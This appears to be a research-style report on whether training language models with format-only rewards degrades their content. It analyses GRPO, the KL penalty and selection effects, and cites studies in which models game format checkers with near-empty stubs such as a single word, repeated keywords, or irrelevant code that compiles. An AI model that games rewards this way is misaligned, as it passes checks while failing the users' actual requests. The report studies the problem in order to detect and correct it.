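# Reward hacking under format-only rewards: does training a language model on structure degrade its content?

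## How format checks are used as training rewards

A format checker is a program that tests whether a text has a required form, without judging its content. It might count words, look for a keyword, or check whether the text parses as JSON, a common notation for structured data. Developers of large language models use these programs to measure how reliably a model follows formatting instructions. They also use them in training, where the checker's result becomes a score and the training procedure adjusts the model to raise that score. A score that comes from format checkers alone is a format-only reward.

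A reward based only on word count gives the same score to a careful 200-word answer and 200 words of gibberish, so a model could in principle earn more reward while its answers get worse. This would be reward hacking, which means gaining reward through behaviour that does not serve the reward's purpose. Experimental results seem mixed on whether this happens. Answers to open-ended requests became markedly worse in some runs, but accuracy rose in several mathematics runs.

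### From a score to an update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible response $y$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy. Each rollout receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward rollouts more probable.

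The reward for training chatbots used to come mostly from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, replaced the reward model with a program and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program gives a fixed reward if the response is verifiably correct and none otherwise. For a mathematics problem, "correct" means that the final answer matches the known one, but for an instruction such as "answer with at least 400 words" it means only that the response obeys the instruction, whatever else it contains. Exactly half of the 29,946 training prompts in *Tulu 3* included such instructions.

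Many of the experiments on format rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A reward of 1 means little by itself, since an easy check yields it almost every time, so training needs a baseline to compare it with. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a further network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate that baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward. If $\bar r$ is that average and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

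$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe in at most 150 words, the checker counts words, and two of eight sampled responses stay within the limit. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing response gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failing one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update then pushes up the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two short recipes and pushes down that of every token in the six long ones. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one token's probability. Because the reward depends only on word count, if one of the short recipes is good and the other leaves out the mascarpone, both get +1.73.

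The strength of the push depends on how many responses in the group pass:

| Responses that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

When all eight responses pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight fail. Such a group contributes nothing to the update. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, describes a training loop that discards these groups and samples new prompts to fill the batch. A format check therefore affects training only while the model sometimes fails it.

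*Olmo 3* also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, because dividing enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses get the same score. Without this division, the advantages in the tiramisu example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

### The KL penalty

Nothing in the advantage formula keeps the model close to the way it wrote before training. Developers often add a term that does. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

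$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \rho(y) \,\big]$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the probability of the response under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over responses sampled from the current policy. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which gives the KL penalty its name. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the response needs an extra $2.3\beta$ of reward to offset the penalty. Under a format-only reward, the penalty is the only term in the objective that depends on how the model answered before training, so it is the only term that discourages changes to the content.

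The strength of the penalty depends on $\beta$, which varies widely in practice. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning models, used 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, which resets the penalty. *Olmo 3* drops the penalty and reports that this did not lead to over-optimisation, the stage at which the measured reward still rises while the intended quality falls. In *Tulu 3*, however, the policy's average benchmark score was typically lower the further the policy drifted from its starting point.

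### Three families of checker

*REFF* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines a format checker as a program that takes a query and a response and returns 1 if the response fits the format and −1 otherwise. Most other work uses 1 and 0. Format checkers vary widely in complexity and fall roughly into three groups: checks on tags, checks on constraints in running text, and checks against a schema or compiler.

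The simplest format checks look for tags. The best-known example is from early 2025, when DeepSeek trained a model named R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a format reward for enclosing the reasoning in its tags, alongside an accuracy reward for getting the answer right. The tags make it easy for both people and software to separate the reasoning from the answer. Many later projects copied this arrangement. In *Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025), the check is a single pattern match that returns 1 or 0. The function also receives the correct answers as an input but does not use them.

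Constraints on the text are more varied. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, assembled the standard set, IFEval, as a test. It has 541 prompts built from 25 fill-in-the-blank templates, which cover keywords, language, length, layout, capitalisation, punctuation and similar features. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that models had come to do well on those 25 templates but did much worse on unfamiliar ones. They wrote two more sets, IFTrain for training and IFBench for testing. IFBench has 300 prompts whose constraints do not appear in the training data.

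| Set | Constraints | Use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25 | Test, later also training | Use no commas; write exactly N bullet points; mention a keyword N times |
| IFTrain | 29 | Training | Never repeat a word; put every word in square brackets; begin and end with the same word |
| IFBench | 58 | Test on unseen constraints | Include exactly N numbers; write every Nth word in French; keep two statements to every question |

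Pyatkin's team called training on such constraints IF-RLVR. Developers append one or more constraints to an ordinary request from a public collection and reward the model for those it meets. They combine the results in different ways. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses the fraction of constraints met, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i(c_i, y)$, where each checker $v_i$ returns 1 or 0. *Olmo 3* gives a reward of 1 only if the response meets every constraint. A response that meets four of five constraints scores 0.8 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

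A few of these constraints override the request. One in IFTrain tells the model to repeat the request word for word and not to answer it. A model that obeys has done what the user asked, but a grader who treats its reply as an answer to the original request will score it low.

Schema and compiler checks test output that other software will read. A schema lists the fields a JSON object must have and the type of value each may hold. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA generated about 9,000 tasks in which the model summarises a document according to a schema. The model earns a reward only if its output matches the schema exactly. NVIDIA left out any reward for the meaning of the summary "for simplicity", so an object with the right fields and invented values would earn the full reward. NVIDIA has since extended such data to YAML, XML, TOML and CSV for a larger model, according to *NeMo Data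 Designer* (2026). Yao and colleagues' tasks include writing captions with at most 42 characters a line and two lines a block, and writing programs that compile in XDL, a language for describing chemical procedures.

A compiler checks only format, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. Unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected result, check content. This difference is easy to miss in a training set where every task gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such training set, in which a text must meet all its constraints, a JSON object must validate against its schema, and a program must pass up to 50 tests. The JSON reward checks only structure, while the program reward also checks whether the program works.

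### Why developers use them

Developers reward correct formatting partly because the format itself matters. Software that expects a tool call in one notation breaks when it gets another. Agarwal and colleagues work on converting drug manufacturers' production records, where a badly formatted timestamp can become a compliance problem.

Format checks are also used because they are convenient. Zhou and colleagues built IFEval around "simple, interpretable, and deterministic" checks because human grading is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and grading by another language model is subject to that model's biases and mistakes. These advantages also apply to training, which can require scores for millions of responses. Format checks need no answer key, whereas a mathematics reward requires problems with known solutions. Pyatkin and colleagues could therefore produce between 60,000 and 100,000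 training prompts for most of their experiments by attaching random constraints to existing requests. Yao and colleagues even trained on the queries in their test set, which was not cheating in the usual sense because the checker never needed the answers.

Programs also look safer than learned reward models. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, it had seen reward hacking with them in large training runs. Persuasive phrasing cannot change a word count, but a word count measures only length, so a model can still earn the reward with poor content.

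Checkers make mistakes even about format. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with a set postscript. If the model puts the postscript in bold, the added formatting marks cause a plain text comparison to reject a compliant response. Their "loose" score therefore repeats the check after removing such marks, or the first or last line, but this also passes some responses that break the rule.

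### The question, stated exactly

Yoon and colleagues split a user's prompt into two parts. The request $x$ is the task, such as writing a recipe, and the constraint $c$ is the checkable condition attached to it. A format checker computes $v(c, y)$ from the constraint and the response $y$, without using the request. Content quality $q(x, y)$ measures how well the response does the task. It can be accuracy where there is a right answer, similarity to a reference text, or a judge's rating.

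The question is whether training that raises the average of $v(c, y)$ lowers the average of $q(x, y)$. A fair comparison uses the same prompts, with the same constraints, before and after training. Otherwise, a difference in quality could come from the constraints rather than the training. For example, Pyatkin and colleagues mention a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Any model that obeys will write a worse recipe than it would have without the constraint, whether or not it was trained on format.

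### Format-only rewards and format terms

Most recipes for deployed models combine rewards for format and correctness, but the proportions vary considerably. *DeepSeek-R1* gives accuracy and format equal weight. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that reasons about images, gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and format 0.2. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives 2.0 for a correct answer to a school mathematics problem and up to 1.7 in total for five formatting features, including the right tags and the presence of a number in the response. A wrong answer with perfect formatting can therefore receive 46% of the maximum reward, compared with 20% under the Skywork weights.

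On problems the model cannot solve, a mixed reward acts as a format-only reward, even if the format weight is small. Suppose all eight responses in a group get the answer wrong, but two have the right tags. With the Skywork weights, those two receive 0.2 and the other six receive 0. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so GRPO assigns advantages of +1.73 to the two and −0.58 to the six. These are the same advantages that a format-only reward would produce, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

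Once every response has the right form, the format term adds the same amount to each reward, so subtracting the mean removes it and only correctness counts. *Video-ToC* (2026) reports a case close to this, in a model that answers questions about videos. Before reinforcement learning began, the model already followed the required format well. Adding a format reward changed its accuracy on three benchmarks by at most 0.3 points, and the developers dropped it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends having no separate format reward from the start and counting format only when the answer is right.

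Large training runs also combine format and content rewards by applying them to different prompts. In *Olmo 3*, 30,186 of the 104,869 prompts for the reasoning model carry a reward for constraints alone, while the mathematics, code and chat prompts carry rewards for content. *Nemotron 3 Nano* likewise mixes schema tasks with mathematics, programming and question answering. The paper reports that training on all these environments together gave stable gains, whereas training on a single one often caused lasting declines on other benchmarks. Runs in which format checkers supply the entire reward, like those of Pyatkin and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, are mostly research experiments. They isolate the effect of the format reward, but they also remove the other tasks that might have limited that effect.

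## Why rewarding format could lower content quality, and why it might not

The argument that format-only rewards damage content has three premises. First, a format checker gives the same score to a full answer and an empty one of the same form. Second, training makes the outputs that pass most easily more common. Third, those outputs have less content. Several papers rely on one or another of these premises, but this report combines them into a single argument. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

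The first premise is true by definition, but it establishes little. A reward that ignores content does not push against content either.

The premise does imply that the reward cannot reveal a fall in quality. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. If a checker accepts some wrong responses, the full training record (prompts, responses, rewards and everything computed from them) looks the same whichever accepted responses are wrong. A pass rate that climbs to 100% is therefore compatible with better, unchanged or ruined content, so someone has to check the content separately.

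### What the KL penalty preserves

The usual objection to the second premise is that the KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point. For one fixed prompt, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update on evidence: the reference policy is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward and the penalty fit under one logarithm:

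$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Now let the reward be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Every passing response gets the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ and every failing one gets the factor 1. For two passing responses the factors cancel:

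$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

Suppose that the model's passing responses originally included three full answers for every stub, a response that has the required form but almost no substance. The optimal policy keeps that three-to-one ratio, however small $\beta$ is. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar case, a chatbot that must never curse. The ideal policy drops every response that contains a curse and does not change the relative probabilities of the others.

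The objection is therefore half right. The penalty does little to keep the policy near its original pass rate, because the odds of passing grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 70 billion with the $\beta$ of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*. But the penalty does preserve the mix of responses within the passing group.

GRPO departs from this objective in two ways. It divides by the standard deviation, and its estimate of the KL penalty has a different gradient from the true penalty. The cancellation still holds under both changes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the optimum of each successive GRPO step with a true KL penalty and again finds one common factor for all passes and another for all failures. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the push towards passing, since the odds of passing now grow by a factor of about $e^{2/\beta}$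 or more. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse the penalty that GRPO uses. The factor is no longer exponential, but it still depends only on the reward, so responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds. For large groups, their formula for a question with two possible answers, applied to "pass" and "fail", puts at least 99.8% of the probability on passing when $\beta$ is 0.04. Both analyses leave out GRPO's clipping rule.

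### The selection effect

If the mix within each group stays fixed, average content can change only because the policy produces more passes and fewer failures. This is the selection effect. Let $p$ be the share of responses that pass under the reference policy and $p^*$ the share that pass at the optimum. Let $Q_{\text{pass}}$ and $Q_{\text{fail}}$ be the average quality of the two groups. Then

$$Q^* - Q_{\text{ref}} = (p^* - p)\,(Q_{\text{pass}} - Q_{\text{fail}})$$

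Training raises the pass rate, so the first bracket is positive and the change in quality has the same sign as the second. Quality rises if passing responses were better than failing ones before training, and falls if they were worse.

Average quality could fall on a prompt with an awkward constraint. Before training, 80% of the responses might fail the check with a quality of 7 out of 10, while 15% pass as full answers with a quality of 6 and 5% pass as stubs with a quality of 2. The average is then $0.80 \times 7 + 0.15 \times 6 + 0.05 \times 2 = 6.6$. The passing responses alone average $(0.15 \times 6 + 0.05 \times 2)/0.20 = 5.0$, and the overall average approaches 5.0 as $\beta$ goes to zero.

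Rewarding format can raise accuracy even when the reward doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose half of a model's responses to a mathematics problem pass a check for answer tags. Of the responses that pass, 70% are correct, compared with 10% of those that fail, perhaps because a solution that breaks off early has neither a closing tag nor an answer. Accuracy starts at $0.5 \times 70\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 40\%$ and approaches 70% as training makes more responses pass.

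| $\beta$ | Awkward constraint: pass rate | Awkward constraint: quality | Answer tags: pass rate | Answer tags: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 6.6 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 6.2 | 73% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 5.7 | 88% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 5.1 | 99% | 70% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | 70% |

The selection effect also has a limit. In the first example, no value of $\beta$ can bring average quality below 5.0, the average for responses that passed from the start. Stubs grow from 5% to 25% of all responses, but they remain 25% of the passing ones.

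Format checkers can reject good content, which is the only reason failing responses can be better than passing ones. Moya and colleagues assume a checker that accepts every correct response. Under that assumption, every response that fails is incorrect, so selecting the responses that pass can only raise accuracy. Format checkers routinely violate this assumption. For example, an excellent recipe of 160 words fails a 150-word limit.

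### When the responses that pass say less

The third premise concerns the sign of $Q_{\text{pass}} - Q_{\text{fail}}$, which depends on the constraint. Many constraints forbid something or apply to every sentence, so a longer response has more chances to break them. Suppose each sentence a model writes independently has a 90% chance of ending with a required emoji. A ten-sentence answer then passes 35% of the time, compared with 81% for a two-sentence answer.

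Yoon and colleagues give an example with this constraint from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Its explanation of relativistic speed had eleven sentences before training on format checks and two afterwards, one of which was "Every sentence ends with an emoji." Another language model, used as a judge, rated the explanation's quality 5 out of 10 before training and 2 afterwards.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) measured how responses shortened over a whole training run of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the IFTrain constraints. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0, and the median length of responses to validation prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, it was 18. Some high-reward responses contained only the words the constraint required. On prompts of a similar form, the same model's answers did not shorten when the reward also scored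 content. The two sets of prompts covered different topics, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the missing content score caused the shortening.

A constraint can also encourage long, empty responses. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a trained model had to answer a problem about the price of flowers in at least 972 words and include a list of unrelated keywords. It printed the keywords in bold over and over. Similarly, the model that Yao and colleagues trained only on XDL, the language for chemical procedures, wrote short, simple programs that compiled but had nothing to do with the requested procedure.

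Other checks don't support the third premise. For example, putting a finished solution between tags doesn't make the solution worse. Yao and colleagues describe format and quality as usually aligned and only sometimes opposed. The relation also seems to vary between models. Pyatkin and colleagues examined how the compliance of four existing models correlated with a judge's rating of how well they answered the request. The correlation was most positive for a Tulu 3 model and most negative for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. However, these correlations are across different prompts, while the selection effect depends on differences between responses to the same prompt, where the correlation may have a different sign.

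### Where real training departs from the exact result

The exact result assumes a KL penalty, a reward with only two values, and a training run that reaches the optimum. It also assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately. None of these assumptions holds in real training runs.

The KL penalty may be missing. Pyatkin and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero when they trained base models, which have not been trained as assistants. The objective then scores all policies that always pass equally, whether they write only full answers or only stubs. Korbak and colleagues show that omitting the penalty leads to distribution collapse, in which the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs and nothing rewards variety among them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the objective, and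 finds that the KL penalty counteracts it but needs careful tuning. A very small penalty may not help much. In the model of noisy rewards in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), any positive $\beta$ stops the policy from ending up entirely on bad answers, but it can get arbitrarily close as $\beta$ shrinks. Mroueh points out that *Tulu 3* had already found reward hacking on checkable constraints when the penalty was weak.

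A toy calculation suggests which passing responses win when there is no penalty. Give the policy one adjustable number per response, turn those numbers into probabilities with the standard softmax formula, and follow the gradient of the pass rate. The ratio between two passing responses then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big)(1 - p)$$

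where $p$ is now the current pass rate. Whichever response is already more probable pulls ahead. This favours short outputs. The probability of any particular 200-word answer is a product of hundreds of token probabilities and is therefore tiny, while a one-word reply can be fairly likely. A single stub can overtake every individual full answer even if full answers as a group are three times as common. In a real network similar responses move together, which weakens this effect, but the calculation shows that a reward can be neutral about content and still lead to a policy that is not.

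Chance in sampling also matters. Suppose a model produces a compliant stub once in 50 attempts and a compliant full answer once in 1,000. A group of eight responses then contains a compliant stub 15% of the time and a compliant full answer 0.8% of the time. Each update raises the probability of only the passing responses in the sample, making them more likely to appear in the next round. The full answers may disappear before training has reinforced them more than a few times.

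Shared weights matter as well, because an update that raises one response also changes many others. Moya and colleagues work out what this does to the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Let $p$ be the acceptance rate and $q$ the hacked share, so that the probability of a correct response is $p(1-q)$. Correctness falls while reward rises when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

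where the dots stand for rates of change. The right side is what correctness gains from more acceptance, and the left side is what it loses as accepted responses shift towards errors. Under the exact KL optimum $q$ stays constant for each prompt, so the left side is zero.

They identify two forces that move $q$. One always pushes toward errors, and it strengthens as errors make up more of the accepted responses, because the update comes from those responses. The other can push either way, and it pushes toward errors when the change in weights that separates correct responses from rejected ones also makes errors more likely than correct responses. In their simulations, correctness rose throughout when the initial hacked share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the start when it was 50%.

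They also tested a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. The model first learned from demonstrations that were 30% correct, 30% copied from the hint and 40% answers the checker would reject. If its responses had the same mix when GRPO began, selecting for accepted responses alone would have raised it to about 50% correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying works the same way on every prompt, while applying the rules takes different steps each time, which may be why copying became so dominant. A short or empty reply to a format constraint also works the same way on every prompt.

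Yoon and colleagues' results let us look for such a shift in format training. They grouped test prompts by whether the model's response passed before and after training. Where both responses passed, the exact result predicts no change in average quality, because both come from the same distribution. Quality fell by 1.26 points out of 10, averaged over five model configurations. Where a failure became a pass, it fell by 2.05 points, some of which selection could explain. The test is imperfect, since the constraints were new to the models and the training reward gave partial credit, but the drop among responses that had already passed is hard to explain by selection.

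Qwen3-1.7B's responses to one prompt show such a shift. The prompt asked it to explain a piece of Python code without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model passed with a short, adequate explanation that scored 7, but after training it passed with the single word "config", which scored 1. Goldstein and colleagues' length figures also suggest this shift, because the median fell from 28.5 to 18 words after the reward had reached its maximum, when almost no failures were left to remove.

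A strong penalty did prevent the damage in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, but compliance barely improved. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with seven values of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, average quality stayed at its original 3.98, while compliance on IFBench rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. At the exact optimum, a $\beta$ of 0.05 would multiply the odds of passing by about 500 million. Unfamiliar constraints may explain some of the gap between that prediction and the result, but the run probably stopped far from the optimum. If so, the penalty protected content mainly by keeping the model from learning much, and the reassuring ratio of full answers to stubs applies to a policy that training never reached.

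Partial credit changes the exact result. Yoon and colleagues rewarded the fraction of constraints met, which creates more than two groups, and the odds between them shift by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Small differences can be decisive. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a bound for a penalty of the kind that Vojnovic and Yun attribute to GRPO. If $\beta$ is 0.001 and one way of answering earns at least 0.2 more than all the others, the others together keep at most 0.5% of the probability. A difference of 0.2 arises, for example, when one way of answering meets all five constraints and the others meet at most four.

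Quality can then rise before it falls. Suppose 60% of responses meet neither of two constraints and have an average quality of 3, 35% meet one and average 7, and 5% meet both and average 2. The overall average starts at 4.35. At the optimum for $\beta = 0.5$ it is 4.8, for $\beta = 0.25$ it is 4.3, and it approaches 2 as $\beta$ goes to zero. As the penalty weakens, probability moves first from the worst-formatted responses to the middle group, which has the best content, and then to the stubs that meet both constraints.

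### The factor missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues describe the problem with Bayes' rule. A good response to a request $x$ with a constraint $c$ should be probable under

$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x, y) \times p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor, $p(c \mid x, y)$, is the probability that the response meets the constraint. The second, $p(y \mid x)$, is the probability of the response given only the request. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", because the formula leaves out a divisor that is the same for every response and so does not affect which one is best. A format checker supplies only the first factor. The reply "config" scores 1 on that factor but would be a very unlikely answer to someone who asked what a function does.

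The second factor could come from the KL optimum. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the optimum becomes the reference policy restricted to passing responses. This is the same product, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, c)$ in place of $p(y \mid x)$. The difference matters if the model already tends to write stubs when the prompt contains a constraint, because the KL penalty then preserves that tendency.

When the penalty is too weak to have much effect, the second factor is effectively missing. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with a $\beta$ of 0.001, the average log-probability per token of its responses, given the request alone, fell from −1.50 to −5.91, or from roughly 22% to 0.3% per token. Yoon and colleagues' method CALIF puts a version of this factor back into the reward. However, probability is only a rough guide to quality, because repetitive text is also highly probable.

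### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and real conflict

Reward hacking and over-optimization are different, though they often occur together, and Pyatkin and colleagues write that the reward hacking in their runs "could also be called over-optimization". A third phenomenon can look like either.

Moya and colleagues use a definition by Skalse and others, under which a reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the reward while lowering true performance. Almost any format-only reward is hackable in this sense, since a policy that writes only correctly formatted stubs scores higher than one that writes excellent answers in the wrong format. A reward can meet this definition whether or not training finds such a policy.

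In over-optimisation, quality falls late, often after a stage in which quality and reward both improved. Quality rose and then fell this way in Moya and colleagues' simulation with a 30% hacked share, and stopping at the peak would have kept the gain. The awkward-constraint example has no such peak, because selection on a single prompt with a pass-or-fail reward moves quality in only one direction. Stopping early would only make the loss smaller.

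Some format constraints conflict with the request no matter how the model was trained, as with the tiramisu recipe that can't repeat a word. A model that writes the best answer the constraint allows isn't exploiting the reward. The reply "config" is different, because the model's earlier answer met the same constraint and still explained the code.

A single drop in quality can have both causes. In the awkward-constraint example, the average fell from 6.6 to 5.0. If 6 is the best quality the constraint allows, a model that always obeyed with full answers would have lost 0.6 points, and the other 1.0 comes from the stubs.

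## Measuring content quality, and the loss caused by the constraint itself

Separating the quality lost to the constraint from the quality lost to training requires a measure of quality and an estimate of how good an answer the constraint allows. Both are hard to get. The usual measures of quality also depend on features other than content, such as length, layout or where the answer appears, and training on format changes these features.

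### Language models as judges

For open-ended requests, researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares responses. Pyatkin and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the request without its constraint and had it score how well each response answered. This stops the judge from giving credit for following the constraint, which the checker already measures, but it also hides the reason for an odd answer. For example, one IFBench constraint requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Even the best possible summary under that rule would look clumsy to a judge given only the request for a summary.

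Some IFBench constraints override the request, as does the IFTrain constraint that forbids answering it. One is "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests". It is in the published list even though Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy the question or the constraint but not both. Other IFBench tasks, such as counting from 10 to 50 in multiples of 7, have no request apart from the constraint, so removing the constraint would leave the judge with nothing to compare the response to.

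The judge's instructions are ambiguous too. The judge must give a score from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and "how well it conforms to the constraints", but it is shown no constraint. Yoon and colleagues use almost the same instructions to rate a response as an answer to the request alone. If the judge were shown the constraint, its score would mix quality with compliance, so a response that gained two points for compliance and lost two for lack of content would get the same score as before. The depth criterion also puts any answer that has to be short at a disadvantage.

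When a judge compares two responses, their order can affect the verdict. Yoon and colleagues therefore show each pair in both orders and count a win only if the judge prefers the same response both times. Of 1,500 such comparisons between two training methods, 213 ended as ties, including every pair where the verdict changed with the order.

A judge might rate text lower because of its formatting. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested this by asking models to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, and having GPT-5.2 rate each text with and without the markup. Qwen3-32B's LaTeX writing scored 6.8 points out of 100 lower than its unformatted writing when the markup was left in and 7.8 points lower when it was removed, so the markup had not caused the low rating. For Qwen3-8B, removing the markup shrank the gap from 13.7 to 10.1 points, which suggests that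 the judge did penalize the markup a little, though most of the loss remained.

Goldstein and colleagues compared judges with people on the narrower task of deciding whether a passage meets one stated criterion, usually about its content. Annotators found that 227 of 305 cases met the criterion and 78 did not. The best judge, Gemma-4-31B, reached a macro-F1 of 0.73. F1 combines precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives found), and macro-F1 averages it over the two possible verdicts. The judge accepted 221 of the 227 passages that met the criterion, but also 45 of the 78 that did not. When given the whole document instead of only the relevant passage, it accepted 292 of the 305 cases, and its macro-F1 fell to 0.54.

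A judge this lenient makes a decline look smaller than it is. If the same error rates held in another experiment, a fall in the share of good answers from 80% to 60% would look like a fall from 89% to 81%. These rates may not apply to the 1-to-10 scores, which involve a different question. But they suggest that judges can accept bad content as well as mark good content as bad, so their bias does not always exaggerate the harm from format training.

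### Benchmarks that include more than format

AlpacaEval 2 avoids hidden constraints by using ordinary requests. A judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. Pyatkin and colleagues used this benchmark to check whether format training had affected other skills. It does not measure how well a model answers when a constraint is present, since a model could write normally for AlpacaEval and give stub answers whenever a prompt contains a checkable condition.

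The score also has to be compared with the model's score before training. A Qwen2.5 7B model scored only 1.1 after format training, but that alone is not evidence of a decline. The training started from a base model, and Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the model's low scores to that.

Rubric benchmarks replace the single rating with a list of criteria. Experts wrote the criteria for AdvancedIF, typically six to ten per prompt. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions with about four constraints each, including conditions and steps that depend on earlier steps. FollowBench adds constraints across five levels of difficulty. All three cover content as well as form.

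The way a benchmark combines its criteria affects what it can detect. AdvancedIF's overall pass rate counts only responses that meet every criterion, while its micro pass rate is the share of all criteria met across responses. A response that meets nine of its ten criteria adds nothing to the first rate but adds nine passes out of ten to the second. FollowBench makes the same distinction between its hard and soft satisfaction rates.

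Averages can also hide a tradeoff between format and content, because a gain in one can partly offset a loss in the other. ComplexBench reports separate scores for word choice, meaning, usefulness and format. After Yoon and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B on format checks, its format score rose while its usefulness score fell.

### Likelihood and length

The average log-probability per token, which Yoon and colleagues also track, needs no judge:

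$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The prompt here contains only the request $x$, so a response that ignores the request usually scores low, but so does a good response to an unusual constraint.

Repetition, by contrast, raises the likelihood score. When Yoon and colleagues added a direct bonus for likelihood to the format reward, Qwen3-1.7B's average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 51% per token. Judged quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The share of distinct two-token sequences dropped from 0.713 to 0.177, so a simple count of repeated phrases would have detected this failure, even though it looked like an improvement when measured by likelihood.

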